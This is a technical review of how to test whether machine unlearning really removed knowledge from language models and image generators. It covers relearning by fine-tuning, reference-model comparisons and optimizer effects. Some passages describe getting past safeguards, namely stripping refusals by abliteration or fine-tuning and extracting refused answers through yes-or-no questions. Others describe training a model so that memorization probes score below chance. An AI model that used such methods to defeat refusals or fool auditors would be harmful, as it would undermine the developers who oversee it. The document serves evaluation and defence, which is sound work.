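Here $a_u$ and $a_0$ are the two accuracies in the original formula. Perfect removal now scores 0 and complete failure scores 1. The table shows the results of both formulas on Xiao and colleagues' figures for RMU.

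| Facts | Original | After RMU | After training on T | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The correction matters a great deal when little of the knowledge comes back, but hardly at all when most of it does. The most resistant combination in Xiao and colleagues' main comparison scored 26.4% on the biology questions after retraining. The raw rate of 0.41 seems to show that two fifths of the knowledge returned, but the corrected rate is only 0.04. Deeb and Roger's 88% would correspond to a corrected rate of about 0.80 for an original model that scored 64%, so most of the knowledge was still there.

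Some papers report only how many percentage points a model regains when it is fine-tuned after unlearning, but a small gain does not show that the unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures this gain on WMDP for eleven unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B. The model regained 27 points after RMU and 30 after a variant, Adaptive-RMU. It regained about one point or less after six other methods, but none of the six had succeeded. Three had barely changed the model, so there was little to regain, and the other three had badly damaged its general abilities. A report should therefore give the original, unlearned and fine-tuned scores together, along with a measure of general ability.

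Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate what a user could get out of the model. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged only 40–47% of the recovered answers to be genuine. The rest contained contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. To test whether a model can reproduce a phone number or a passage of a novel, the tester should make it write out the answer.

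### Facts that fine-tuning had added

Deeb and Roger's fourth list gave a different result. It paired randomly generated names with random birth years, so the facts were certain to be independent. But they could not have been in any model's pretraining data, so the researchers first had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning and retraining on T, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

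With the correction for guessing, 35% is close to nothing. If the original scored about 98% on this list, as the model in the hiding experiment did, then a rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 34%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31%. (That is above 25% probably because they kept the highest of many noisy scores.)

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that a second round of training can easily reverse. Pretraining may spread the same fact more widely, through many documents and over a much longer time. The experiment does not test this explanation and covers only one list of fine-tuned facts.

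In the first version of the paper, retraining on T did recover the facts, but the list contained some names twice with different birth years. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and correcting the list reversed the finding. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, Roger uses this result to warn that benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. A developer who wants to remove something a model learned in pretraining should test on pretraining knowledge.

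### Recovering a word that the fine-tuning text leaves out

But invented facts can come back too. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benign relearning, the return of removed material after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove 200 questions and answers about ten of TOFU's invented authors from a small model, Phi-1.5. They picked one book for each author and fine-tuned the unlearned model only on text that never mentioned those books.

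One of the authors is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose books include *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Asked to continue from the first title, the original model gave the second, while the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions and answers that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model gave *Le Petit Sultan*. That title is made up and appears nowhere in the fine-tuning text, so it must have come from the weights.

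The other experiment used Llama-2-7b, which Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels and on discussions of them. They removed this material with Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains the model on substitute text. Then they excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" and fine-tuned the model on a sample of the rest. One test question was which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The model's answer changed from "Emily" before this second fine-tuning to "Hermione Granger" after it.

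In both experiments, the missing word came back in more than 70% of attempts when Hu and colleagues stopped the unlearning early. The rate fell as they ran it longer. Anyone reporting such a test should therefore say how far the unlearning went and how much it harmed the model, since a method can look fragile or sturdy depending on when its training stopped.

That may partly explain why these invented titles returned and most of the invented birthdays did not. Another difference is that the text about Al-Kuwaiti's first book names the same author as the question about his second, whereas strangers' birth years are unrelated.

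The same approach recovered wording. Hu and colleagues made a chat version of Llama-2-7b memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, removed the excerpt, and fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione written by GPT-4. When they then gave the model the first half of an 80-word passage, its continuation overlapped with the real text much more than it had just after the removal, especially when the removal method was gradient ascent or NPO. If a developer removes a novel from a model, fans who fine-tune the model on plot summaries might therefore recover some of the novel's wording.

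### Personal data

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 removal methods on personal details from the Enron emails, a collection of about 500,000 messages that a US regulator made public. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on this material and news articles, and trained a reference model on the news articles alone. After removal, they asked each model direct questions, such as for a named person's email address. They repeated the questions with a few examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table shows the share of personal details that each model produced correctly.

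| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Gradient ascent and NPO look almost perfect in the first two columns and fail in the third. Fine-tuning also raised the original model's score, from 14.5% to 60.6%, because plain questions had not elicited much of what it had memorized. This is a good reason to compare an unlearned model with an original given the same fine-tuning. Gradient ascent would have a recovery rate of 3.7 if it were measured against the original's 14.5% from before fine-tuning.

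The model has to write out the address, so the retrained reference's accuracy replaces the 25% guessing level as $g$. The reference had never seen the emails, but it got 13.1% right after fine-tuning, probably because many addresses follow a pattern and it learned from the 50 examples how to build one from a name. With 13.1% as $g$, the corrected rates are 0.87 for gradient ascent, 0.92 for NPO and 0.11 for RMU.

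RMU's low figure needs two qualifications. The model's score on questions about the retained news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4, so it may have lost the ability to answer most questions, whatever the topic. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the RMU model for ten passes over the examples and the reference model for three, so the gap between them might be larger or smaller with equal training.

The removal methods had only a fifth of the private records to work from, on the reasonable assumption that a developer never has a complete list. Gradient ascent still suppressed the unlisted records. Direct questions recovered only 0.4% of them, but 54.7% came back after fine-tuning, nearly the same share as for the listed records. This is what one would expect if gradient ascent had taught the model to avoid a whole kind of answer without erasing the individual addresses. That would also explain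 why 50 examples were enough to bring back so many others.

Chen and colleagues tested unlearning of facts in running text, using the birth dates and birthplaces of the authors described in TOFU. Gradient ascent cut correct answers to zero. After fine-tuning, the model recalled 26% of the facts it was meant to forget, compared with 42% for the original model and 2% for the reference model. Recovery was partial, but a developer who had promised to delete those people's details would still have broken the promise.

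### Which text to fine-tune on

A claim that the weights contain no information about the forget set should be tested by fine-tuning the model on part of that set and holding back the rest as V. This is the hardest of the common tests for a method to pass, and the result is easy to interpret because V is independent of the fine-tuning data. The tester needs some of the removed material, which is no obstacle for a developer. An outsider might have a few leaked records or a library copy of the book.

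Someone with no access to the forget set can still find public text on the same subject, so a developer should test with that too. Hu and colleagues did this with WMDP and Zephyr, a version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning on general public text, which they had checked for direct answers to the test questions. That check is essential, and harder than keeping T and V apart, because public text can contain an answer in other words. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some published tests put substantial new information into the model.

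Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text, such as customer emails or recipes, tests what ordinary downstream users may bring back by accident. In a toy experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Fine-tuning on lists that broke off at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back in 100% of trials. English women's names brought it back in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. Researchers disagree about what makes a text effective, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure matters most. A tester should therefore try several kinds of unrelated text before calling a model safe for ordinary use.

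### How much fine-tuning to do

A test that stops early can pass a model that fails a few steps later. In the experiment with names, when the memorized lists contained the pair seven times, "Mark" came back in 8% of trials after 7 steps of fine-tuning, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. A pair that had occurred only once did not come back. But more training isn't always better, as Hu and colleagues found with TOFU's book titles, where success fell after 40 steps. The tester should score the model at intervals and report the highest result along with the number of steps it took.

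The choice of step size matters as much. Deeb and Roger tried six sizes, with six passes over T each time. They searched more widely on a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder, and recovered as much as from an untreated model. Xiao and colleagues trained for up to 100 passes on WMDP. Training that long would be useless in a test that trains on the same facts it scores, because the model would learn them. When T and V are independent, the tester can train for as long as the budget allows without teaching the model the answers in V.

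V has to be large enough for the result to mean something. For $n$ questions with right-or-wrong scoring, the 95% margin of error is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}}$$

The margin is 7.8 percentage points for the 157 questions in Deeb and Roger's V. Averaging two runs with different choices of V, as they did, reduces it to 5.5. Xiao and colleagues' biology list has only 144 questions, so a fifth of it is about 29, and the margin could be as wide as 18 points. They score the probability the model gives to the right answer, which is normally less noisy, but small differences between methods on so few questions are still weak evidence.

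### Fine-tuning for the worst case before release

A skill doesn't divide into separate sets for fine-tuning (T) and testing (V). Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on some tasks is bound to help with others. For a dangerous skill, the developer can instead measure how capable the model becomes after the most effective fine-tuning anyone could plausibly give it.

OpenAI made this measurement before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and computer security, to find out how capable a malicious user could make it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" level in the company's safety framework. It might have added slightly, but not substantially,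 to what was possible in biology with the open-weight models then available. OpenAI says that these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI also showed the work to outside reviewers, including METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) covers the fine-tuning and testing methods. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

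OpenAI's test was not a test of unlearning, because it had no forget set and a good result would not have shown that any knowledge was missing from the weights. But it was stricter than a relearning test in one respect, because anything the fine-tuning teaches the model counts against the developer. OpenAI also used its own training tools and staff, and a bigger budget than most attackers could match. When an academic group fails to restore a capability, a better-funded group might still succeed, and the developer is usually in the best position to find out. However, the comparison with other open-weight models holds only for August 2025. Making the same argument for a new release would require a new comparison with the models available at the time.

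## Tell recovery from new learning, and a true pass from a false one

The main objection to a relearning test is that fine-tuning can teach a model something it never knew. Deeb and Roger address this by holding back some facts from the fine-tuning and testing the model on those. This doesn't work when the tester fine-tunes on the whole forget set, or when each example helps the model learn the others, as with a class of pictures or a programming language. In those cases, the tester needs to give the same fine-tuning to a second model that certainly lacks the material and compare the two.

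### Compare with the retrained reference

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, made this comparison with TOFU's invented authors and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They removed a tenth of the authors from one copy of the model and trained a reference model without them. Then they fine-tuned every model on the complete set, including the removed authors. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can finish word for word when given the beginning. A score of 0.46 means the model can finish the answer after being given a little over half of it.

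| Passes over the data | Retrained reference | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.200 | 0.649 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

The reference had not previously been trained on these authors, so its rise from 0.060 to 0.365 is entirely new learning. If an unlearned model scored 0.365 after ten passes, a tester could not tell recovery from new learning. But the RMU model exceeded 0.365 after one pass, and the NPO model scored higher after one pass than the reference did after five. Early readings are the most useful, because any model will learn the answers with enough training.

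Fast relearning alone does not prove that fine-tuning recovered stored knowledge. Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling the weights can change the speed of relearning, and an unlearned model may differ from its reference in other ways unrelated to stored facts. These effects might explain a small gap in speed between the two models, but a gap as large as RMU's is hard to explain that way.

Image classifiers give a more extreme case of new learning. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to remove the airplane class from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained ten reference models without airplanes. Then they fine-tuned the models on five airplane pictures and counted the training passes until a model recognized 90% of a separate set.

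| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

Five pictures were enough to teach the class to most of the references, so recovery to 90% proves nothing by itself. The evidence against SSD and POUR-D is that they got there sooner and lost much less accuracy on the other classes. If SSD's models were no different from the references, its three runs would be the fastest three of the thirteen only once in 286 times. (The runs may not be fully independent, which would make this less impressive.)

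SCRUB's recovery is the fastest in the table, but it is not real. Its models had probably become something like a classifier that labels every picture an airplane, which scores 100% on airplanes and 0% on everything else. The references had partly shifted toward this behavior too. A tester should therefore report retain-set accuracy at the moment of recovery.

Amnesiac passes this test but does worse on another one. Yong and colleagues froze all but the last layer of each network and trained a new last layer on all ten classes. The new layer recognized 75% of the airplane pictures for Amnesiac and 45% for a retrained reference. The reference reached 45% using features it had learned for other objects, so the baseline is 45% rather than the 10% expected from guessing. Amnesiac's higher score suggests that its network still separated airplanes from the other classes, although fine-tuning on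 five pictures did not restore its ability to recognize them. Yong and colleagues tested only the removal of whole classes from image classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about removing single records or about language models.

The same kind of comparison can come out either way for one removal method. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed the digit 1 from a small generator of handwritten digits (trained on the MNIST collection) and male faces from a generator of celebrity portraits (CelebA). They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 of the removed images for 50 steps, and did the same to a retrained reference. With $p_t$ for the share of generated images that show the removed class after $t$ steps, and $p^r_t$ for the same share in the reference, they report

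$$\frac{|p_{50}-p_0|}{|p^r_{50}-p^r_0|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model changed as much as the reference. UNO, the paper's own method, scored 0.27 on the digits and 1.36 on the faces. All four methods tested on the faces scored above 1.

Each share comes from 128 generated images, so the ratios must come from whole-number counts. For faces, the published values fit a rise of 70 images for the reference and 95 for UNO's model. For digits, they fit rises of 111 and 30, respectively. The 25-image gap on faces is larger than chance in sampling 128 images would normally produce. However, Mandal and Gottwald ran each test only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

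Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digits were forgotten and that information about the faces remained in the weights. The conclusion about the faces seems right. The digit result is harder to interpret. A model equivalent to the reference, which never saw the digit, would score about 1, and a model that scores 0.27 is harder to teach than the reference. The low score is no sign of residual information, but it also doesn't match the reference.

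A reference can also show when the tester has caused the recovery. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram (2026) reset the numbers that a 67-million-parameter model uses to represent 140 names. Its accuracy on questions about those names fell to 6%, then rose to 82% when they copied in the corresponding numbers from another model. Copying such numbers into a model trained on text without those names also raised its score, from 3% to 60%, so much of the knowledge had come from the donor model rather than from facts that survived deeper in the network.

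### Controls when there is no reference

A developer without a retrained reference can fine-tune the unlearned model on invented facts alongside the removed ones. Invented facts can't have been in the weights, so the model's progress on them shows how fast it learns something new. Removed facts that return much sooner were probably still in the weights. The two sets should be as alike as possible. A true fact may be easier to learn simply because it fits with others the model kept.

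Researchers can also use invented facts to measure how a model scores when it is guessing. Proud and Fram did this with films that don't exist, giving four possible directors for each. Measuring the score is better than assuming 25%, since a model may favour famous names or the first option.

A model with random weights is a useful control for probes. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell texts that a model had memorized, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases of them. They then tested the probe on an unseen memorized text. To allow for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of the same procedure on two sets of paraphrases. The remaining gap was 0.323 for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 0.188 for the same network with random weights, so more than half of what looked like memory was present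 without training.

A model with similar general training that lacks the removed facts is a much fairer control for fine-tuning than an untrained one. The untrained model hasn't learned language, so it would learn the facts very slowly, and almost any trained model would seem to recover them by comparison.

### The model is broken, or nothing was removed

Fine-tuning may bring nothing back because the removal worked, but *TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou) reports the same result for three broken models and three that had hardly changed. The broken models can be identified by their performance on ordinary text, usually measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it rises when a model predicts text badly. On encyclopedia articles, the unlearning methods gradient ascent and LoKU+FILA raised perplexity about a thousandfold, while RMU left it unchanged.

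TRIAGE adds a measure taken from inside the model. For a set of texts $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, it computes

$$F_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

which is large when a small change in that weight has a large effect on the loss. The tester computes these values before and after unlearning and asks where they moved. RMU changed them by 7.1% on the target texts and 0.2% on the encyclopedia. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.2% and 15.3%, which suggests general damage. The three methods that had removed nothing changed them by less than 1% everywhere.

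These measurements are noisy (gradient ascent's 15.3% has a margin of ±16 points), and Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a change in sensitivity does not prove the knowledge is gone. In fact, models whose sensitivity to the target texts changed more tended to recover more. For a simple pass-or-fail check, perplexity and a general-knowledge test identify the same broken models with less effort.

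Tests on general text can miss damage to knowledge related to what was removed. After RMU, perplexity rose about a hundredfold on biology and computer-security texts that the model was supposed to retain. Accuracy on related MMLU subjects fell by 28%, compared with 48% on the WMDP questions. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of one novel should therefore also test it on other novels by the same author.

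The digit experiment in *UNO* also produced a broken model. Gradient ascent had the best possible ratio, 0.000, but the resulting model no longer drew recognizable digits of any kind. Its FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, was 612, against 20.7 for the original model.

A model from which nothing was removed can look just as robust. As a control, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, moving them about as far as real unlearning would. WMDP accuracy on computer security barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retained data then lowered it by another 2.7 points, so ranking methods only by the change after fine-tuning would put the noise above every serious method in the comparison. Checking the score before fine-tuning avoids this mistake.

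Another useful check is whether the unlearned model can still learn. Proud and Fram taught eight invented facts to a model edited with PISCES, a method that looks for the internal features behind a concept. The edited model learned five, compared with six for the unedited model. Eight facts are too few to measure a modest loss of learning ability, but the result shows that the edited model could still learn new facts.

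### The test was too weak

Chen and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. With each optimizer, they fine-tuned the same RMU model on the same data for one pass, at a nominal step size of $10^{-4}$. Before fine-tuning, the model had an extraction strength of 0.035 and a general usefulness score of 0.581.

| Optimizer | Extraction strength afterwards | Usefulness afterwards |
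|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.035 | 0.574 |
| Adafactor | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| AdamW | 0.134 | 0.445 |
| Adagrad | 0.597 | 0.590 |

A tester who chose SGD would have reported perfect resistance. Chen and colleagues say that three of the five settings did not count as attacks, because the two SGD runs recovered nothing and Adafactor ruined every model. AdamW also narrowly misses their threshold, which is a gain of at least 0.10 for some method.

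AdamW, the usual optimizer, does work at a better step size. The RMU model's recovery was only 0.047 at $5\times10^{-6}$, but it rose to 0.461 at $10^{-5}$ and 0.611 at $2\times10^{-5}$. At $10^{-4}$, fine-tuning damaged the model so much that recovery fell to 0.134. Testing only at $5\times10^{-6}$ or only at $10^{-4}$ would therefore have produced a false pass.

Counting training in passes can also mislead a tester. One pass over the removed authors alone left the RMU model at 0.038, but one pass over the removed and retained authors together took it to 0.461. The difference could come from the retained data or from the amount of training, because the removed authors are a tenth of the set and a pass over them gives about a tenth as many steps. Comparing the two runs at the same number of steps would separate these explanations.

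Testers can't try every fine-tuning recipe, but they can check that the one they choose works on a model known to contain the material. Proud and Fram planned to test whether fine-tuning would restore film facts that their method had deleted from a small model. They dropped the test because their attack recovered less than half of what RMU had suppressed in the same model, so they could have learned nothing about the deletion from a failed attack.

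Mandal and Gottwald's membership inference tests have the same weakness. They use a model's loss on an image to infer whether the image was in the training data. The standard score is the chance that a training image has a lower loss than a new one, so 0.5 is the level of guessing. The unlearned models scored close to 0.5, but on the removed digit the original model scored 0.48, even though it had trained on those images. Because the test could not detect the images before unlearning, its failure to detect them afterwards is not evidence that unlearning removed them.

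Probes can also mislead an auditor by scoring below chance. Rupa and Andy developed a training method that changes the direction in the hidden representations that a probe uses to detect memorization. After this training, the accuracy of a probe choosing between "memorized" and "not memorized" fell below 50%, towards zero. The training had reversed the signal without removing it. Swapping the answers of a probe that is wrong 90% of the time makes it right 90% of the time, so such low accuracy doesn't prove erasure.

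Rupa and Andy's remedy is to report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. That raises the score expected by chance, especially when the auditor also picks the best of several layers. In one of their tests, a probe on randomly shuffled labels scored above 0.929 one time in twenty. An auditor has to work out this threshold for each test and compare the result with it, not with 50%.

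### The tester asked in only one way

In the Reflection study, Proud and Fram looked for a method developers could use to remove a dangerous ability found when evaluating a finished model. The method had to withstand fine-tuning and abliteration and leave other skills intact. They used facts about places and films, and programming in Perl, as harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ability. No method they tried met all the requirements.

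Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone stripped out the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. To recover the answers without fine-tuning, Proud and Fram had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, suggest candidates such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They then asked the refusing model about each one ("Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? Answer Yes or No") and took the name with the highest probability of "Yes" relative to "No". When the right answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

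The 90.8% excludes questions for which the small model never suggested the right answer. Over all 159 questions, the refusing models got 83.7%, while taking the small model's most frequent suggestion got 85.2%, so someone who wanted to know the capitals could have just asked the small model. Together, the three figures imply that the right answer was on the list for about 92% of the questions, and that the most frequent suggestion was right in about 92% of those cases. The experiment is good evidence that refusing a question is different from lacking the answer, but weaker evidence about how much an attacker gains. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the 159 facts while planning it.

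RMU gave a clearer result. In the eight runs that edited a late layer of the network, the model ranked the true completion first for only 47–60% of the facts. But when Proud and Fram ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave to "Yes", the true one came first for every fact, so the edits had not removed the facts. These edits, like the other 16 RMU settings, also did more damage elsewhere than the study allowed.

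The experiment on film directors used decoy direction optimization, a defence meant to mislead anyone who looks for the part of the weights that controls refusal. Proud and Fram removed the refusals from all five models that passed their initial checks. Those models then named the right director for 0–46% of the films, compared with 57–61% for models without the defence. When given four options, the attacked models ranked the right director first 94–99% of the time. The gap between their naming and ranking scores is less striking than it looks, because the two scores come from different films and Proud and Fram kept only attacks after which the ranking score was at least 90%.

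A developer who tests only direct questions can miss all of this. A developer can check by asking for the same fact as an open question, a choice between candidates and a yes-or-no question, before and after fine-tuning. Testing only one kind of attack can also mislead. One form of refusal training preserved at least 89% of refusals under abliteration, while ordinary refusal training preserved none, but eight steps of fine-tuning removed the refusals in both cases.

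### Perl came back after eight examples

A skill needs a different test, because a model can produce text that looks like Perl but doesn't run. Proud and Fram had Qwen3-8B attempt 33 programming problems four times each, then ran the programs it wrote. They wanted to cut its Perl performance by at least half, while lowering its Python and Bash pass rates by less than 10 points and barely raising its loss on ordinary text.

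Applying RMU to all 36 layers made Perl performance decline slowly and then collapse. The share of working programs fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. It was hard to stop in time, and in a later trial three of five runs damaged Bash too much before removing enough Perl. The probability the model assigned to correct programs was a poor warning of lost performance. At nearly the same drop in probability, models treated with RepNoise had lost 76–93% of their Perl performance, while models treated with NPO had lost only 8–15%.

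Editing a single layer worked better at first. All five runs reached the target without exceeding the limits on damage, while edits to more layers did so in at most two of five runs. But when Proud and Fram fine-tuned the five single-layer models on eight Perl examples, each regained at least half of what it had lost.

The study has no reference model trained without Perl, so it does not strictly separate recovery from new learning. Eight programs cover very little of a language, so it is much more likely that they restored access to what the model already knew than that they taught it Perl. Still, a model that knows Python and Bash would pick up some Perl from any examples. Giving the same eight programs to a capable model trained without Perl would settle whether the result was recovery or new learning.

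### Rounding changed the result

Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with less than three decimal digits of precision. Converting a weight $w$ to bf16 rounds it to the nearest value available, so a change $\Delta w$ that moves it away from zero disappears if

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w|\rfloor - 8}$$

For a weight of 0.0123, the limit is about 0.00003, or 0.25% of its value. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the step size per step. Ten steps of $10^{-6}$ add up to 0.00001, which is lost in the conversion. With steps of $10^{-5}$, the total is 0.0001, which is large enough to remain.

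Rounding the weights to 16 bits can hide a recovery. Proud and Fram removed Perl from a model, fine-tuned it with 20 combinations of step size and number of examples, and ran the programs that the 16-bit and 32-bit versions wrote. With eight examples and steps of $10^{-6}$, the 16-bit version showed 82% less recovery than the 32-bit one, with an uncertainty range of 51% to just over 100%. With steps of $10^{-5}$ and above, it kept almost all the recovery. Releasing a model in bf16 is therefore no defence, because a downstream user can take bigger steps or keep the weights in 32 bits.

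Rounding a model's weights can also undo a removal. In early runs with two removal methods, the probability of correct Perl programs had fallen 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the 32-bit model as in the saved 16-bit copy. A developer who tested the 32-bit model but released the 16-bit copy would have overstated the removal. But these figures come from one run per method, and a follow-up test was inconclusive. The model's calculations also changed from 32 to 16 bits, so rounding the stored weights may not be the only cause. Proud and Fram cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which compressing the weights to 4 bits restored unlearned information.

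Rounding can erase many of the changes to a model's weights with little effect on its behavior, so counting the erased changes can't replace testing the model. In eight models fine-tuned to stop refusing, conversion erased 37–41% of the intended weight changes, but the number of requests they complied with, out of 200, changed by at most eight. Developers can check this by scoring the exact file they will release, in the format people will run, and then repeating the relearning test in 32 bits.

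### How much weight the Reflection study can bear

Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training is not currently enough, on its own, to argue that an open-weight model is safe. Their models had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest that companies release, and a few facts or one programming language may not behave like expertise across a whole field. They chose some settings after seeing results, and several comparisons rest on a single run. They also did not try every method. Four attempts to find and delete only the relevant parts of a network produced no clear advantage, but one was inconclusive because edits at randomly chosen places sometimes resisted recovery too.

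These limits weaken the claim that removal can never work more than they weaken the study's own conclusion. A developer who wants to rely on removal has to show that it holds, and failures on harmless facts in small models are a reason to ask for that evidence. The eight-example result is the most damaging, because those five models had passed every check the study applied before fine-tuning.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next check |
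|---|---|---|
| Removed material returns much faster than in the reference | The weights still held some of it | Accuracy on the retain set at the same point |
| It returns at about the reference's speed | New learning | Other question formats and held-back facts |
| Nothing returns, and general ability is poor | The model is broken | Perplexity on ordinary text; learning of invented facts |
| Nothing returns, but the score was high before fine-tuning | Nothing was removed | The original model's score |
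| Nothing returns, and the model is otherwise healthy | Real removal or a weak test | The same recipe on a model known to hide the material |
| Direct questions fail but yes-or-no questions succeed | The model refuses or suppresses the answer | Candidate answers, before and after fine-tuning |
| Scores differ between 32-bit and 16-bit versions | Rounding erased part of a change | The released file, then the relearning test in 32 bits |

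## Remove a concept from Stable Diffusion and check that it stays out

A tester can check whether a concept is gone from an image generator by fine-tuning the model on pictures of other things and then prompting it for the concept again. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased a group of celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the prompt "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston" stopped producing her likeness. After they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities, the same prompt produced her likeness again. The new pictures did not show her, so the likeness must have come from the weights.

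### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In version 1.4, the compressed version is a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers. Generation starts from a block of random noise, called the seed, and a network called the U-Net predicts the noise to subtract.

The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture. Each position in the picture supplies a list of numbers called a query, $q$, and each token of the prompt supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer passes on to that position

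$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of $q$. With the prompt "golf ball on snowy terrain", positions near the middle might give most weight to "ball" and those around it to "snowy". Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each of these parallel units is an attention head.

UCE edits the matrices that produce the keys and values. Of ESD's three versions, one retrains only the cross-attention layers, another (ESD-u) retrains everything else in the U-Net, and the third retrains the whole U-Net.

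Erasing a concept differs from removing particular training images. A photographer who wants one photograph of a church removed won't mind if the model draws other churches. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, counts an image as forgotten when the model can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood, and a concept as forgotten when this holds for every image in the category. The tests below are for concepts, but single images can also reappear after removal, a problem covered in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026).

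### The test, in order

1. Erase the concept and keep a copy of the original model for comparison.
2. Prompt the erased model directly ("golf ball on grassy course") and indirectly, with synonyms or with descriptions that leave out the name ("a small dimpled white ball on a tee"). Use many seeds. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model can pass with one fixed seed and still draw the erased concept from others, in response to ordinary prompts.
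3. Fine-tune the model on unrelated subjects, in the ways that users do. DreamBooth ties a new subject, such as the user's own dog, to a rare word by training on a few photographs. Custom Diffusion has the same purpose but changes a smaller part of the network. LoRA trains a small adapter.
4. Repeat the same prompts with the same seeds. Add prompts for things the model was supposed to keep. Suriyakumar and colleagues asked one fine-tuned model for an airplane and got an automobile, which they had erased.
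5. Count how often a classifier finds the concept. Then check picture quality on ordinary prompts, usually with FID and with the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

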